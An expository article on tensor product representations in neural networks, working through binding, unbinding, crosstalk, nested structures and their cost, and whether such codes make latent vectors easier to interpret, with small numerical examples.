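# Tensor product representations in neural networks and interpretable factor binding

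## Factors, codes and the binding problem

A tensor product representation (TPR) stores a structured object, such as a sentence or a picture of a room, in a single vector (an ordered list of numbers). Each part of the object has a role, which is its position or type, and a filler, which is whatever occupies that role. In "cats chase dogs", the word "cats" fills the role of subject. A TPR multiplies each filler's vector by its role's vector and adds up the products. Paul Smolensky described the method in 1987 in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*. He wanted neural networks, which compute with patterns of activity spread over many units, to represent the kind of structure that traditional AI wrote in symbols.

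Some researchers now build image models whose internal codes are tensor product representations, while others look for these representations in trained networks, including large language models, that were not designed to have them.

### Latent vectors and autoencoders

A latent vector is a vector that a network computes from its input and then uses in place of that input. A simple example comes from the autoencoder, which *An Introduction to Discrete Variational Autoencoders* (Jeffares and Liu, 2025) describes as a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a bottleneck. The encoder takes an image x and outputs a latent vector z, usually much shorter than x. The decoder takes only z and outputs a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to lower the reconstruction loss, commonly the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences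 between corresponding numbers in x and x̂.

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. If z has only ten, the decoder must reconstruct the image from those, so they need to carry what matters most about it. However, the loss does not determine what any one of the ten numbers means, which makes such codes hard to interpret.

The encoder of a variational autoencoder outputs a probability distribution over latent vectors, often a Gaussian with a mean and a variance for each coordinate. The decoder reconstructs the input from a sample of that distribution. Training also keeps these distributions close to a simple fixed one, so that a latent vector drawn from the fixed distribution decodes to something sensible. A plain autoencoder does not ensure this.

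Codebook quantisation instead restricts the latent vector to a learned list of K vectors, the codebook. The autoencoder in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) replaces each encoder output with the nearest codebook entry and passes that entry to the decoder. With a codebook of (1, 0) and (0, 1), an encoder output of (0.9, 0.2) becomes (1, 0). Choosing the nearest entry provides no usable gradient for training the encoder, so the method copies the gradient at the decoder's input (how the loss changes as that input changes) to the encoder's output. Two further loss terms move the codebook entries towards the encoder's outputs and the outputs towards the entries. In one experiment, the model reduced images of 128 by 128 pixels to a 32-by-32 grid of choices from 512 entries, using about 43 times fewer bits, and the reconstructions were only slightly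 blurred.

### Three ways to hold several factors

A factor of variation is one of the independent properties that generate a data item. Artificial datasets make these factors explicit. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) provides pictures of a single object in a coloured room, generated from six factors: 10 floor colours, 10 wall colours, 10 object colours, 8 sizes, 4 shapes and 15 orientations. Every combination occurs exactly once, which makes 480,000 images. The example throughout is a picture of this kind with a red floor and a blue wall, and for now only those two factors matter.

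A scalar code gives each factor its own number. If red is 0.0 and blue is 0.6 on a scale of hues, the room's code is (0.0, 0.6), and anyone who knows the order of the factors can change the wall's color by changing the second number. This suits properties that vary along a line, such as size. It suits shape less well. The dataset labels its four shapes 0 to 3, although no shape lies between two others.

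A vector-slot code gives each factor a block of several numbers and places the blocks side by side. Suppose red is (1, 2) and blue is (3, 1). With the floor block first, the room with the red floor is (1, 2, 3, 1), and the room with the colours exchanged is (3, 1, 1, 2). The survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022) calls codes with one number per factor "dimension-wise" and codes with a block per factor "vector-wise". It identifies capacity as the main difference, since a block can represent a property too complex for one number.

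Smolensky pointed out early on that slots have drawbacks. Like the registers of a conventional computer, dedicated blocks store their contents perfectly but cannot store anything more once they are all full. The layout also does not relate red in the floor block to red in the wall block, so a network that reads the code has to learn the colour twice unless its designers force both blocks to share a format.

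In a distributed code, each factor is spread over many or all of the numbers. A simple way to make one from the blocks above is to store their sum and their difference. Floor plus wall is (4, 3) and floor minus wall is (−2, 1), so the room becomes (4, 3, −2, 1). Repainting the wall in a colour that differs from blue in both numbers changes all four entries. No information is lost, since adding the two pairs and halving the result gives back (1, 2), the red floor, but no single entry represents the floor. Korchemnyi, Kovalev and Panov (2024), in *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images*, make the general point that only the whole vector has an interpretation in a distributed code, not its individual components.

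Disentanglement is, informally, the degree to which a representation keeps separate factors in separate parts, though *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) finds no universal consensus on the term. *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* (Sun, Pagnucco and Song, 2024) follows the usual definition, in which each factor corresponds to its own dimension or contiguous group of dimensions. Scalar and vector-slot codes can both meet this definition, but it fits distributed codes badly. The code (4, 3, −2, 1) fails it, even though one addition and a halving recover the floor exactly. The same code passes if "part" may mean whatever a fixed, simple operation can extract, so distributed codes need their own disentanglement metrics.

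### The binding problem

Much current work on interpreting neural networks starts from an even simpler picture, the additive form of the linear representation hypothesis, which treats a latent vector as a sum of concept vectors. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write this as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where h is the latent vector and each c represents one concept. In an example from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), if "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), then "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). Other versions weight each concept vector by how strongly the concept is present.

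*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, up from five by the end of 2022. The survey's supporting evidence includes a 2024 experiment in which researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge inside the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and steered its text towards the bridge by amplifying that direction. The survey also lists exceptions, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, so the claim that networks represent *every* feature as a single direction is false. The weaker claim that they represent some features this way has plenty of support but is hard to refute, because a failure for one feature or model doesn't rule it out for others.

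A more basic limitation of addition is that it ignores order. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words, so their sums are identical. Adding the roles as further concepts does not help. With red and blue as before, floor as (1, 1) and wall as (1, −1), the vectors for a red floor and a blue wall add up to (6, 3), and so do those for a blue floor and a red wall. The total shows which four concepts are present but not how they are paired. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) illustrates the same problem with a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck.

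The binding problem is how a network can record that particular pieces of information belong together. Neuroscientists ask the same question about the brain, where separate groups of cells respond to colour and to shape. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, trace a simple form of the problem in neural networks back to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. They illustrate the "superposition catastrophe" with a red apple beside a green pear. If a network records only which features are active, it represents this scene the same way as a green apple beside a red pear. The confusion arises when several things have to share the same numbers. Scalar and vector-slot codes avoid it as long as every role has its own reserved place.

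Trained networks overcome the binding problem to some extent, and Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how far in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*. They distinguished the features in a scene (something is red, something is a circle) from its objects (there is a red circle), and defined binding information as the number of bits a representation carries about which possible objects are present. Their test images used eight colours and eight shapes, which gave 16 features and 64 possible objects, and each image showed 18 of those objects. They trained probes, small models that try to read features and objects from a network's vectors, on the vision model DINOv2-Large. The probes could read the features well from the single vector that summarises the whole image, but that vector held only 48.5% of the binding information. The full set of vectors for the image's separate patches held 92%.

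The kind of probe made a large difference. On the summary vector, a linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, found 0.3 bits of binding information beyond what could be inferred from the features, out of about 33 possible. A probe that could also multiply pairs of numbers found 12.5 bits. Much of the binding information in the summary vector could therefore be recovered only through products. A probe measures what an outside reader can extract, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, and the network itself may not use that information.

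### One vector for every combination

An easy fix that keeps addition is to replace the single vector for "cats" with two unrelated vectors, one for cats-as-subject and one for cats-as-object. "Cats chase dogs" is then the sum of cats-as-subject, chase-as-verb and dogs-as-object, while "dogs chase cats" uses different vectors for cats and dogs. The linear representation hypothesis allows such atomic pair codes, so the binding problem increases the number of concepts the hypothesis needs rather than refuting it.

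If each filler-role pair is atomic, with its own vector, the number of vectors is the number of fillers times the number of roles. In 3D Shapes, ten colours can appear in three places (floor, wall and object), which takes 30 pair vectors, compared with 13 if colours and places have separate vectors. Zhang and McCoy study small networks that copy or reverse sequences of six symbols from a vocabulary of 20, which would take 120 pair vectors or 26 separate ones. A language with 10,000 words and 50 grammatical positions would take 500,000 pair vectors or 10,050 separate ones, and 50 is a low figure because sentences nest inside one another. For this reason, McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to use atomic pairs.

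The number of vectors alone is perhaps not decisive, given how large these models are, but the loss of similarity is a more serious problem. If cats-as-subject and cats-as-object are unrelated vectors, their geometry doesn't reflect that both concern cats, and a network has to learn about each one separately. A pair that never appeared in training has no vector at all. People easily understand a familiar word in an unfamiliar position, and a network that handles such cases as well as they do presumably builds its pair vectors from parts.

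### Multiplying instead of adding

The outer product is a rule for building them. It takes two vectors and returns a grid that contains every number of the first multiplied by every number of the second. For red, (1, 2), and floor, (1, 1), the top row is 1 × 1 and 1 × 1, and the bottom row is 2 × 1 and 2 × 1. The grid as a whole stands for "red in the role of floor colour". Do the same for the wall, (1, −1), and add the two grids number by number:

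| Room | Floor grid (top row; bottom row) | Wall grid (top row; bottom row) | Sum (top row; bottom row) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red floor, blue wall | (1, 1); (2, 2) | (3, −3); (1, −1) | (4, −2); (3, 1) |
| Blue floor, red wall | (3, 3); (1, 1) | (1, −1); (2, −2) | (4, 2); (3, −1) |

The two rooms now have different codes, whereas plain addition gave them the same one. Their left-hand columns match because, with these role vectors, that column is the vector for red plus the vector for blue. The right-hand column is the floor colour's vector minus the wall colour's, so its signs flip when the colours are swapped. Reading the first sum column by column gives (4, 3, −2, 1), the distributed code from before. This sum of outer products is the tensor product representation of the room. The 13 vectors for colours and places are enough to build all 30 pairs, and every pair that involves red uses the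 same vector for red.

The slot code is a special case of the same construction. If floor is (1, 0) and wall is (0, 1), the sum for the first room has red, (1, 2), as its left column and blue, (3, 1), as its right, so each colour has its own block. If the colour vectors are reduced to single numbers, the result is a scalar code. Smolensky presented the older codes as cases in which the role vector is all zeros except for a single 1. Without that restriction, role vectors can resemble one another. If floor and ceiling had similar vectors, part of what a network learned about the colours of one would carry over to the other.

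## How roles and fillers are bound, read back and nested

Similar role vectors let learning carry over from one role to another, but they make the fillers harder to separate once all the products are added together in one grid. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave the full mathematics of the method he had outlined in 1987. He proved when each filler can be recovered exactly and calculated the errors that arise otherwise.

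### From an object to a grid of numbers

The construction starts with a role decomposition, which doesn't yet involve vectors. It consists of a set of possible fillers, a set of possible roles, and a rule that lists which fillers occupy which roles in each object. The string "aba" becomes the pairs a/first, b/second and a/third, where the slash means "fills the role of". The order of the pairs doesn't matter because the roles already specify position.

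The same string can also be decomposed by giving each letter a role based on its neighbours, so that the b in "aba" has the role "preceded by a and followed by a". Smolensky saw advantages in this for language. The regular ending of an English past tense depends on the sound just before it (compare "buzzed" with "bussed"), not on its position in the word. But neighbour roles cannot distinguish "aaa" from "aaaa", since both strings produce the same set of pairs. Smolensky calls a decomposition faithful if different objects always produce different sets. If two objects produce the same set, no choice of vectors can distinguish them.

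Once every filler and every role has a vector, the representation is the sum of outer products from before:

T = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + … + fₙrₙᵀ

Here f₁ is the vector for the first filler and r₁ is the vector for its role. The ᵀ means the role vector is written as a row, so frᵀ is a grid with one row for each number in f and one column for each number in r. Many papers write this product as f ⊗ r. The size of T depends only on the lengths of the vectors, not on how many pairs it contains.

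The room again has a red floor and a blue wall, with red = (1, 2) and blue = (3, 1), but now floor = (1, 0) and wall = (1, 1). These role vectors are only 45 degrees apart instead of at right angles, which makes the example a better test. Red times floor has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and blue times wall has the rows (3, 3) and (1, 1), so their sum T has the rows (4, 3) and (3, 1).

### Recovering the fillers

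To read the floor colour out of T, one needs a vector that picks out the floor and cancels the wall. The dot product of two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, makes this precise. The unbinding vector uⱼ of a role has a dot product of 1 with that role's vector and 0 with the vector of every other role in the object. Multiplying T by it gives

Tuⱼ = f₁(r₁·uⱼ) + f₂(r₂·uⱼ) + … + fₙ(rₙ·uⱼ) = fⱼ

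because every bracket is 0 except the one for role j, which is 1. This is nearly the whole proof of Smolensky's unbinding theorem. What remains is to show that the unbinding vectors exist, and they do whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. In that case each role vector has some part at right angles to all the others, and rescaling that part gives the unbinding vector. The theorem also assumes that each role has only one filler. If a floor were both red and blue, unbinding would return the sum of the two colours.

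For the floor, the part of (1, 0) at right angles to the wall vector (1, 1) is (0.5, −0.5). Its dot product with the floor vector is 0.5, so doubling it gives the unbinding vector (1, −1). The same steps give (0, 1) for the wall. Then:

- The floor colour is T times (1, −1), which is (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), or red.
- The wall colour is T times (0, 1), which is (3, 1), or blue.

Swapping the colours changes the rows of T to (4, 1) and (3, 2). The same two unbinding vectors now correctly return (3, 1) for the floor and (1, 2) for the wall. These vectors do not depend on the colours, so they need to be calculated only once for all rooms that use these roles.

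The filler vectors do not have to be independent for this to work. Two numbers are enough to represent each of the ten colours in 3D Shapes, provided that no two colours have the same vector. Independence matters when finding where a given colour occurs. The vector (−0.2, 0.6) has a dot product of 1 with red and 0 with blue. Using it to weight the rows of the original T gives −0.2 × (4, 3) + 0.6 × (3, 1) = (1, 0), the floor vector. If both surfaces were red, the result would be the sum of the floor and wall vectors. Smolensky points out that a role usually has one filler, but the same filler can easily occur in several roles.

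### Crosstalk

A simpler way to read T is to multiply it by the role vector itself, which avoids calculating unbinding vectors. With the floor vector (1, 0), this gives (4, 3), the sum of red and blue. The blue part is crosstalk, the contribution of another role's filler to the read-out. In this example, the read-out can't show which colour the floor is, because the room with the colours swapped also gives (4, 3).

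Smolensky worked out how much crosstalk to expect. When one reads role i with its own vector, the filler of role j comes through with a weight, relative to the correct filler, of

(rⱼ·rᵢ) / (rᵢ·rᵢ) = cos θ × |rⱼ| / |rᵢ|

where θ is the angle between the two role vectors and the bars stand for length. For the floor the weight is 1, so blue comes through as strongly as red. For the wall, whose vector is longer, the weight of the unwanted red is only 0.5. Multiplying T by (1, 1) gives (7, 4), and halving that to correct for the length of the wall vector gives (3.5, 2), which is blue plus half of red. If the role vectors are at right angles, the cosine is zero and the crosstalk disappears. Role vectors that also have length 1 are their own unbinding vectors.

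The simple sum has the same form as a classic model of associative memory. Under the Hebb rule, a network stores the link between two patterns by strengthening each connection by the product of the activities at its two ends, so storing several links produces exactly the grid T. Another learning rule, the delta rule, corrects the connections until each role vector retrieves its own filler. For the red floor and the blue wall, it would produce a grid with the rows (1, 2) and (2, −1), which returns red when multiplied by (1, 0) and blue when multiplied by (1, 1). This removes the crosstalk without the need for unbinding vectors, but Smolensky notes that the rule requires repeated presentation of all the pairs, whereas a network using a tensor product representation can add a pair at any time without changing the existing ones.

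### Slot codes in other coordinates

The role vectors behind slot and scalar codes, which have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, are usually called one-hot. Smolensky calls codes with such roles purely local when the fillers are also one-hot, and semi-local when the fillers are patterns over several units. One of his examples of a purely local code is the input of NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English. It received seven letters at a time and had a separate unit for every letter in every position.

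| Role vectors | Filler vectors | Kind of code | Red floor, blue wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | One number each (0.0 and 0.6) | Scalar code | (0.0, 0.6) |
| One-hot | One-hot: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Purely local | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| One-hot | (1, 2) and (3, 1) | Vector-slot code, or semi-local | (1, 2, 3, 1) |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | (1, 2) and (3, 1) | Distributed | (4, 3, 3, 1) |

The last column lists the columns of each grid one after another. A fixed matrix turns one of its bottom two entries into the other, although they look quite different. To see this, we can write the sum of outer products as T = FRᵀ, where the columns of F are the filler vectors and the columns of R are the role vectors. Each column of T is then a sum of the fillers, weighted by the numbers at one position in the role vectors. In the room, the first numbers of floor and wall are 1 and 1, so the first column is red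 plus blue. The second numbers are 0 and 1, so the second column is blue alone.

Let vec( ) stand for stacking the columns of a matrix into one long vector. Then vec(F) is the slot code, and the rule for the columns of T becomes

vec(T) = (R ⊗ I) vec(F)

I is the identity matrix, with as many rows as a filler has numbers. R ⊗ I is the matrix R with each number replaced by that number times I. In the example, its rows are (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying it by the slot code (1, 2, 3, 1) gives (4, 3, 3, 1), as expected.

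If the role vectors are independent, this step is reversible, and the unbinding vectors reverse it. A tensor product representation with independent roles is therefore an invertible linear image of a slot code. If the role vectors also have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the matrix preserves every length and angle. The representation is then the slot code rotated (perhaps with a reflection), or a rotated copy inside a larger space if the role vectors have more components than there are roles. Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky acknowledged in *Distributed Recursive Structure Processing* that their own network's distributed roles saved no units compared with a purely local code, "amounting to a literal rotation in role space".

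An invertible map preserves information, so the distributed form alone does not make a code more informative. It also does not make the code more robust, at least against isotropic noise, which is equally strong in every direction. Rotating such noise leaves its distribution unchanged, so any decoder for the slot code has an equally accurate counterpart for the rotated code.

Linear unbinding produces noisier fillers when the role vectors are not at right angles. If every number in T has noise of variance σ², each number in the recovered filler has noise of variance σ²|uⱼ|². For the floor vector used here, |uⱼ|² is 2, so the noise variance is twice that of a slot code. In general, |uⱼ| is at least 1/|rⱼ| because the dot product of uⱼ and rⱼ is 1. It equals 1/|rⱼ| only when rⱼ is at right angles to all the other role vectors. For role vectors of a given length, linear unbinding can therefore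 at best match the noise variance of a slot code.

Local and distributed codes do differ when something acts on individual numbers separately. Smolensky observed that networks of linear units behave identically with either code, except in the effects of local damage and in what the usual learning rules can learn. The equivalence fails once the units are nonlinear. If the third number of each code is lost, the slot code loses the first number of blue and keeps red intact, but in (4, 3, 3, 1) the first number of both colours becomes unrecoverable. Spreading the damage more widely would help only if the code had spare dimensions to compensate for it, and a slot code could also keep spare copies.

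The slot code in this comparison uses the same vector for red in every block. A tensor product representation always reuses a filler's vector in this way, but an ordinary slot code can use a different one in each block. An experiment comparing the two kinds of code may therefore measure the effect of sharing fillers, of spreading them over many numbers, or both.

The vectors inside a trained network rarely have the size and axes of vec(T), so Zhang and McCoy use a linearly transformed version, W vec(T) + b, where W is a matrix and b a fixed vector. Each filler is then multiplied by a matrix specific to its role, and the results are added together with b. If the roles are independent and W is unrestricted, these role-specific matrices can be anything, so all that remains of the original hypothesis is that each role transforms its fillers linearly and that the contributions of different roles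 add. Exact unbinding also becomes impossible if W maps the code into too few dimensions.

### Structures inside structures

A picture with two rooms brings back the binding problem. Suppose the left room has a red floor and a blue wall, and the right room has a blue floor and a red wall. The left room's grid has rows (4, 3); (3, 1) and the right room's has rows (4, 1); (3, 2), so they add up to (8, 4); (6, 3). But an all-red room, with grid (2, 1); (4, 2), and an all-blue room, with grid (6, 3); (2, 1), have the same sum. The sum shows that there is one floor and one wall of each colour, but not which floor and wall are in the same room.

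This coincidence happens with any choice of vectors, and it limits what a linear network can do with a single room. No weighted sum of the numbers in T can be 1 when the floor and wall match and 0 when they differ. Its values would have to add up to 2 for the two matching rooms and 0 for the two mismatched rooms, but these sums must be equal because the two pairs of grids have the same total. Smolensky proved a general theorem about such cases, with the strings ax, bx, ay and by as his example. A linear associator cannot produce every possible set of outputs for those four strings, so he expected networks to need extra units that respond to combinations of pairs.

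Binding each room, as a filler, to its own role keeps the two rooms apart. Let left = (1, 0) and right = (1, 1). Multiplying every number in a room's grid by every number in its role vector gives a block with two layers, and the blocks for the two rooms are added as before. The first layer of the total is the sum of the two grids, (8, 4); (6, 3), and the second is the right room's grid alone, (4, 1); (3, 2). To read a filler back, the outer role is unbound first. The unbinding vector for left is (1, −1), so subtracting the second layer from the first recovers the left room's grid, (4, 3); (3, 1). The unbinding vector for floor then returns (1, 2), the vector for red.

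Sentences need the same step over and over, because phrases contain other phrases. Linguists and computer scientists often describe such nesting with binary trees, in which every node has at most a left and a right child. Legendre and colleagues gave the two children the role vectors r₀ and r₁ and required the vector s of any tree, with left part p and right part q, to satisfy

s = p ⊗ r₀ + q ⊗ r₁

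The parts may be single words or whole trees. If "cats chase dogs" has "cats" on the left and the phrase "chase dogs" on the right, its code is

cats ⊗ r₀ + chase ⊗ r₀ ⊗ r₁ + dogs ⊗ r₁ ⊗ r₁

Each word's chain of role vectors gives its position in the tree, starting from the word and moving up. For example, "chase" is the left child of the right child. Words at different depths have chains of different lengths, so they do not fit into the same grid. The representation therefore keeps a separate block of numbers for each depth and places the blocks side by side. Words at the same depth can be spread over all the numbers in their block, but different depths remain in separate blocks.

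Fixed matrices can take apart and rebuild trees coded this way. In the single-room example, multiplying T by the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, −1) swaps the colours of the floor and wall. This turns (4, 3); (3, 1) into (4, 1); (3, 2), and the same matrix works for any two colours. For trees, extracting the left part, extracting the right part and joining two trees are also linear operations. *Symbolic functions from neural computation* (Smolensky, 2012) states more generally that any function composed of these operations and replacements of one symbol by another is a single linear map.

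Legendre and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that converted parsed English sentences into logical form, with the verb first, then the agent and then the patient. For the passive sentence "All connectionists are feared by Minsky", the correct order was "feared", "Minsky", "all connectionists". A symbolic program would do this in a series of steps, whereas the network needed one matrix for active sentences, another for passive ones, and a circuit that checked for the passive marker and selected between them. It handled noun phrases of any structure that fitted within four levels. The researchers built the matrices by hand, so the result shows that the code supports such operations but not that networks learn them. Smolensky had begun working on the code in reply to critics who denied that networks could represent constituents properly.

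### What depth costs

Each level of nesting multiplies the size of the code by the length of a role vector. Legendre and colleagues used three numbers for each word and two for each role, so the code for depth d takes 3 × 2ᵈ numbers. The codes for all depths from 0 to D take 3(2ᴰ⁺¹ − 1) numbers in total, which is 189 for five levels below the root. They conceded in a footnote that exact codes for deeply embedded structure are large.

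*How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (Chuma, Otsuka and Sato, 2026) gives a much larger figure, around 10 million units for five levels of embedding, and uses it to argue for its own binding method, which has fixed-length codes. The figure comes from the psychologist Gary Marcus. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he assumed 10 units for each filler and three for each role and calculated (10 × 3)⁵ = 24,300,000, which he judged "not impossible but not terribly plausible either".

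That calculation multiplies in a new filler at every level. In Smolensky's construction the inner tree *is* the filler of the outer one, so the 10 numbers for a word enter the product only once. The fifth level takes 10 × 3⁵ = 2,430 numbers, and all the levels together take 3,640. Since left and right only need two numbers each, even 630 would do. Cost is therefore a weak objection to five levels of embedding, although the growth is real and eventually overwhelming:

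| Levels below the root | Positions in the tree | 3 numbers per word, 2 per role | 10 numbers per word, 3 per role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 21 | 130 |
| 5 | 63 | 189 | 3,640 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 6,141 | 885,730 |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | 6,291,453 | about 52 billion |

With two numbers per role, the code is as large as a slot code with one slot for every position. Giving each position its own independent role vector also produces a code of this size. *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization* (2023) does this with orthogonal roles. A smaller linear code could not return arbitrary fillers from every position, because the fillers would contain more independent numbers than the code. *Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing* (Qiu, 2023) makes the related claim that, among all codes that add up bound pairs, the tensor product is the most compressed that allows unbinding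 without error.

Most of that space goes unused, however. A sentence of ten words occupies only ten of the two million positions in a tree with 20 levels. *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (2024) therefore stores only the filled positions, as a list of filler vectors and a matching list of whole numbers for the roles. Memory then grows in proportion to the number of filled positions. The method never computes an outer product, and its representation is close to an ordinary program's data structure. Other methods keep a single vector but compress it, for example by circular convolution, which introduces some error in the read-out.

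### More roles than dimensions

A code can also stay small if it has more roles than each role vector has numbers. The role vectors then cannot all be independent, so exact unbinding is no longer possible for every filler. Suppose the room also has a ceiling, with the role vector (0, 1) and the colour green = (2, 2). The grid is still two by two, with the rows (4, 5) and (3, 3). Because (0, 1) is the wall vector minus the floor vector, the old unbinding vectors now return mixtures of colours. The one for the floor returns (−1, 0), which is red minus green, and the one for the wall returns (5, 3), which is blue plus green. No other choice of vectors would help in general, because four numbers cannot determine the six in three arbitrary colours. A decoder that knows the list of possible colours may still be able to work out which combination fits.

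Smolensky regarded this gradual failure as a strength. A distributed code can take another item with some loss of accuracy, whereas full slots have no room for one. He called this graceful saturation and defined it in 1990 by two conditions. The code must still change whenever any filler changes, however many fillers there are, and it must eventually fail to distinguish some structures from others.

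He then calculated how quickly errors build up when one picks the role vectors at random, each with length 1 and N numbers, and reads each role with its own vector. The average size of the crosstalk weight between two roles is about √(2/(π(N − 1))), or 0.08 for N = 100, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If the crosstalk from all the other roles added up in the same direction, it would be as strong as the correct filler at about √(π(N − 1)/2) + 1 pairs. That is 13 pairs for N = 100 and 126 for N = 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in N allows only about ten times as many pairs.

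As Smolensky says, this estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because some crosstalk is positive and some negative, so much of it cancels. If the fillers have equal lengths and point in unrelated directions, the typical error is closer to √((n − 1)/N) times the correct filler's length, where n is the number of pairs. With N = 100, the error is about 35% of the filler's length for 13 pairs and reaches the filler's full length only at around 100 pairs.

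The calculation applies to the simple read-out. A hundred random vectors of length 100 are almost certainly linearly independent, so proper unbinding vectors would recover all 100 fillers exactly in the absence of noise. With noise, the results would be worse, because some unbinding vectors become very long as the number of roles approaches 100. With more than 100 roles, exact recovery is impossible, and the choice of role vectors determines how the error is distributed among the roles. Smolensky defined the best role vectors as those that minimise the average squared error of the recovered fillers, and derived a rule by which a network can learn them.

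The drawback of graceful saturation is that an overfull tensor product representation loses some accuracy on everything it contains, including the fillers stored first, whereas an overfull slot code loses only the extra item. Which failure is preferable depends on the use. Approximate recovery of many parts may be enough to recognise a scene, but reading a colour off the code and changing it requires that colour to be separable from the rest.

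## Why a bound code should be easier to interpret, and the objections

If a colour is separable from the rest of a code, people can read it and change it. This is the main reason to expect tensor product representations to be easier to interpret than ordinary latent vectors. The full argument has five premises:

1. The data divide into roles and fillers.
2. A known linear operation for each role returns its filler.
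3. The same filler vector serves every role, so red on the floor and red on the wall are comparable.
4. Subtracting one binding and adding another changes one factor and leaves the others alone.
5. The roles that a network learns match categories that people use.

For an exact code with linearly independent role vectors, the algebra guarantees that fillers can be read out, shared across roles and edited. But the data may not have this structure, and training may not find roles that people would recognise.

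### Reading, comparing and editing

For pictures, Sun and colleagues treat each type of factor as a role and each value as a filler. One 3D Shapes picture becomes the filler/role pairs magenta/floor colour, orange/wall colour, aqua/object colour, large/object size and oblong/object shape. Reading the values back requires the role vectors, because the code alone is not enough to calculate the unbinding vectors.

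In the room with a red floor and a blue wall, red = (1, 2), blue = (3, 1), floor = (1, 0) and wall = (1, 1), as before, so the grid T has the rows (4, 3) and (3, 1). The unbinding vectors are (1, −1) for the floor and (0, 1) for the wall. Both surfaces use the same colour vectors, so a single list of colours is enough to identify the colour read out from either. Multiplying T by the difference between the two unbinding vectors, (1, −2), compares the surfaces directly. The result is (−2, 1), which is red minus blue, and it would be (0, 0) if the surfaces were the same colour.

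To paint the wall red, we subtract blue times wall and add red times wall. The net change is (−2, 1) times (1, 1), a grid with rows (−2, −2) and (1, 1), so the new T has rows (2, 1) and (4, 2). All four numbers in T have changed, but the floor's unbinding vector still returns (1, 2). The subtraction requires the wall's old colour, which we can find by unbinding.

The same arithmetic can move a filler to another role. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, subtracting "clever" as the subject's adjective and adding it as the object's adjective should turn the code for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" into the code for "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

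Zhang and McCoy use this arithmetic to explain additive analogies, in which the difference between two vectors recurs between other pairs of vectors. Suppose a network represents the sequences 2 1 7 and 2 5 7 with linearly transformed TPRs. Everything the sequences share cancels when one subtracts the first vector from the second, including the bias b, and what remains is

W vec((f₅ − f₁)rᵀ)

where r is the vector for second position. The sequences 3 1 0 and 3 5 0 differ by exactly the same amount. But the cancellation only requires that the contributions of the pairs add up. A code with an unrelated vector for every filler-role pair would produce the same analogies, so they are weak evidence that fillers keep their vectors from one role to another.

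### What slot codes already offer

Most of the argument applies equally to vector-slot codes:

| Premise | Slots with separate colour vectors | Slots with shared colour vectors | TPR with independent roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data divide into roles and fillers | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Known linear read-out | Yes, take the block | Yes, take the block | Yes, use the unbinding vector |
| Same filler vector in every role | No | Yes | Yes |
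| Edits to one factor | Yes, replace the block | Yes, replace the block | Yes, replace the binding |
| Roles match human categories | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

A slot code with shared colour vectors is itself a TPR with one-hot roles, so any readability advantage over an ordinary slot code comes from sharing the fillers. Spreading the fillers over all the numbers makes the code slightly harder to read, because unbinding vectors are then needed to recover what a slot code shows directly. Sun and colleagues accept that the values in a slot code are "trivially recoverable". They prefer distributed codes because these might help gradients flow during training, use the available dimensions more fully and resist noise. If all of this is right, a TPR gains those benefits while staying readable, which is a more modest claim than that it is more readable than a slot code.

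The case for TPRs is stronger in networks that nobody designed to be readable. In an illustration from McCoy and colleagues, the letters A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, so the code for the pair CA is (3, 1), which is easy to read. A trained network might stretch and rotate these codes until no single number corresponds to a letter, although the points still form a regular pattern. Examining the numbers individually would then reveal no slots, but fitting a linearly transformed TPR could recover the pattern.

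### Data that do not divide neatly

Idioms are a problem for the first premise. The words of "she kicked the bucket" fill the usual grammatical roles, but the meanings of "kicked" and "bucket" do not combine to give "died". The whole phrase could be treated as a single filler, but the code would then lose its connection to other sentences about kicking. Sun and colleagues use idioms to argue that much real data is only "quasi-compositional", so their Soft TPR allows codes that approximate an exact TPR.

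Ambiguity causes a different problem. A TPR can hold a weighted blend of fillers in one role, so a wall that might be red or blue could be coded as half of each, which gives (2, 1.5). That vector could equally belong to some third colour. Uncertainty that involves several roles at once is worse. Suppose a blurred picture shows either a red floor and a blue wall or a blue floor and a red wall. The average of the codes for these two rooms is the same as the average for an all-red room and an all-blue room, so it no longer shows that the two surfaces differ. A sentence with two possible parses has the same problem if its code is the average of theirs.

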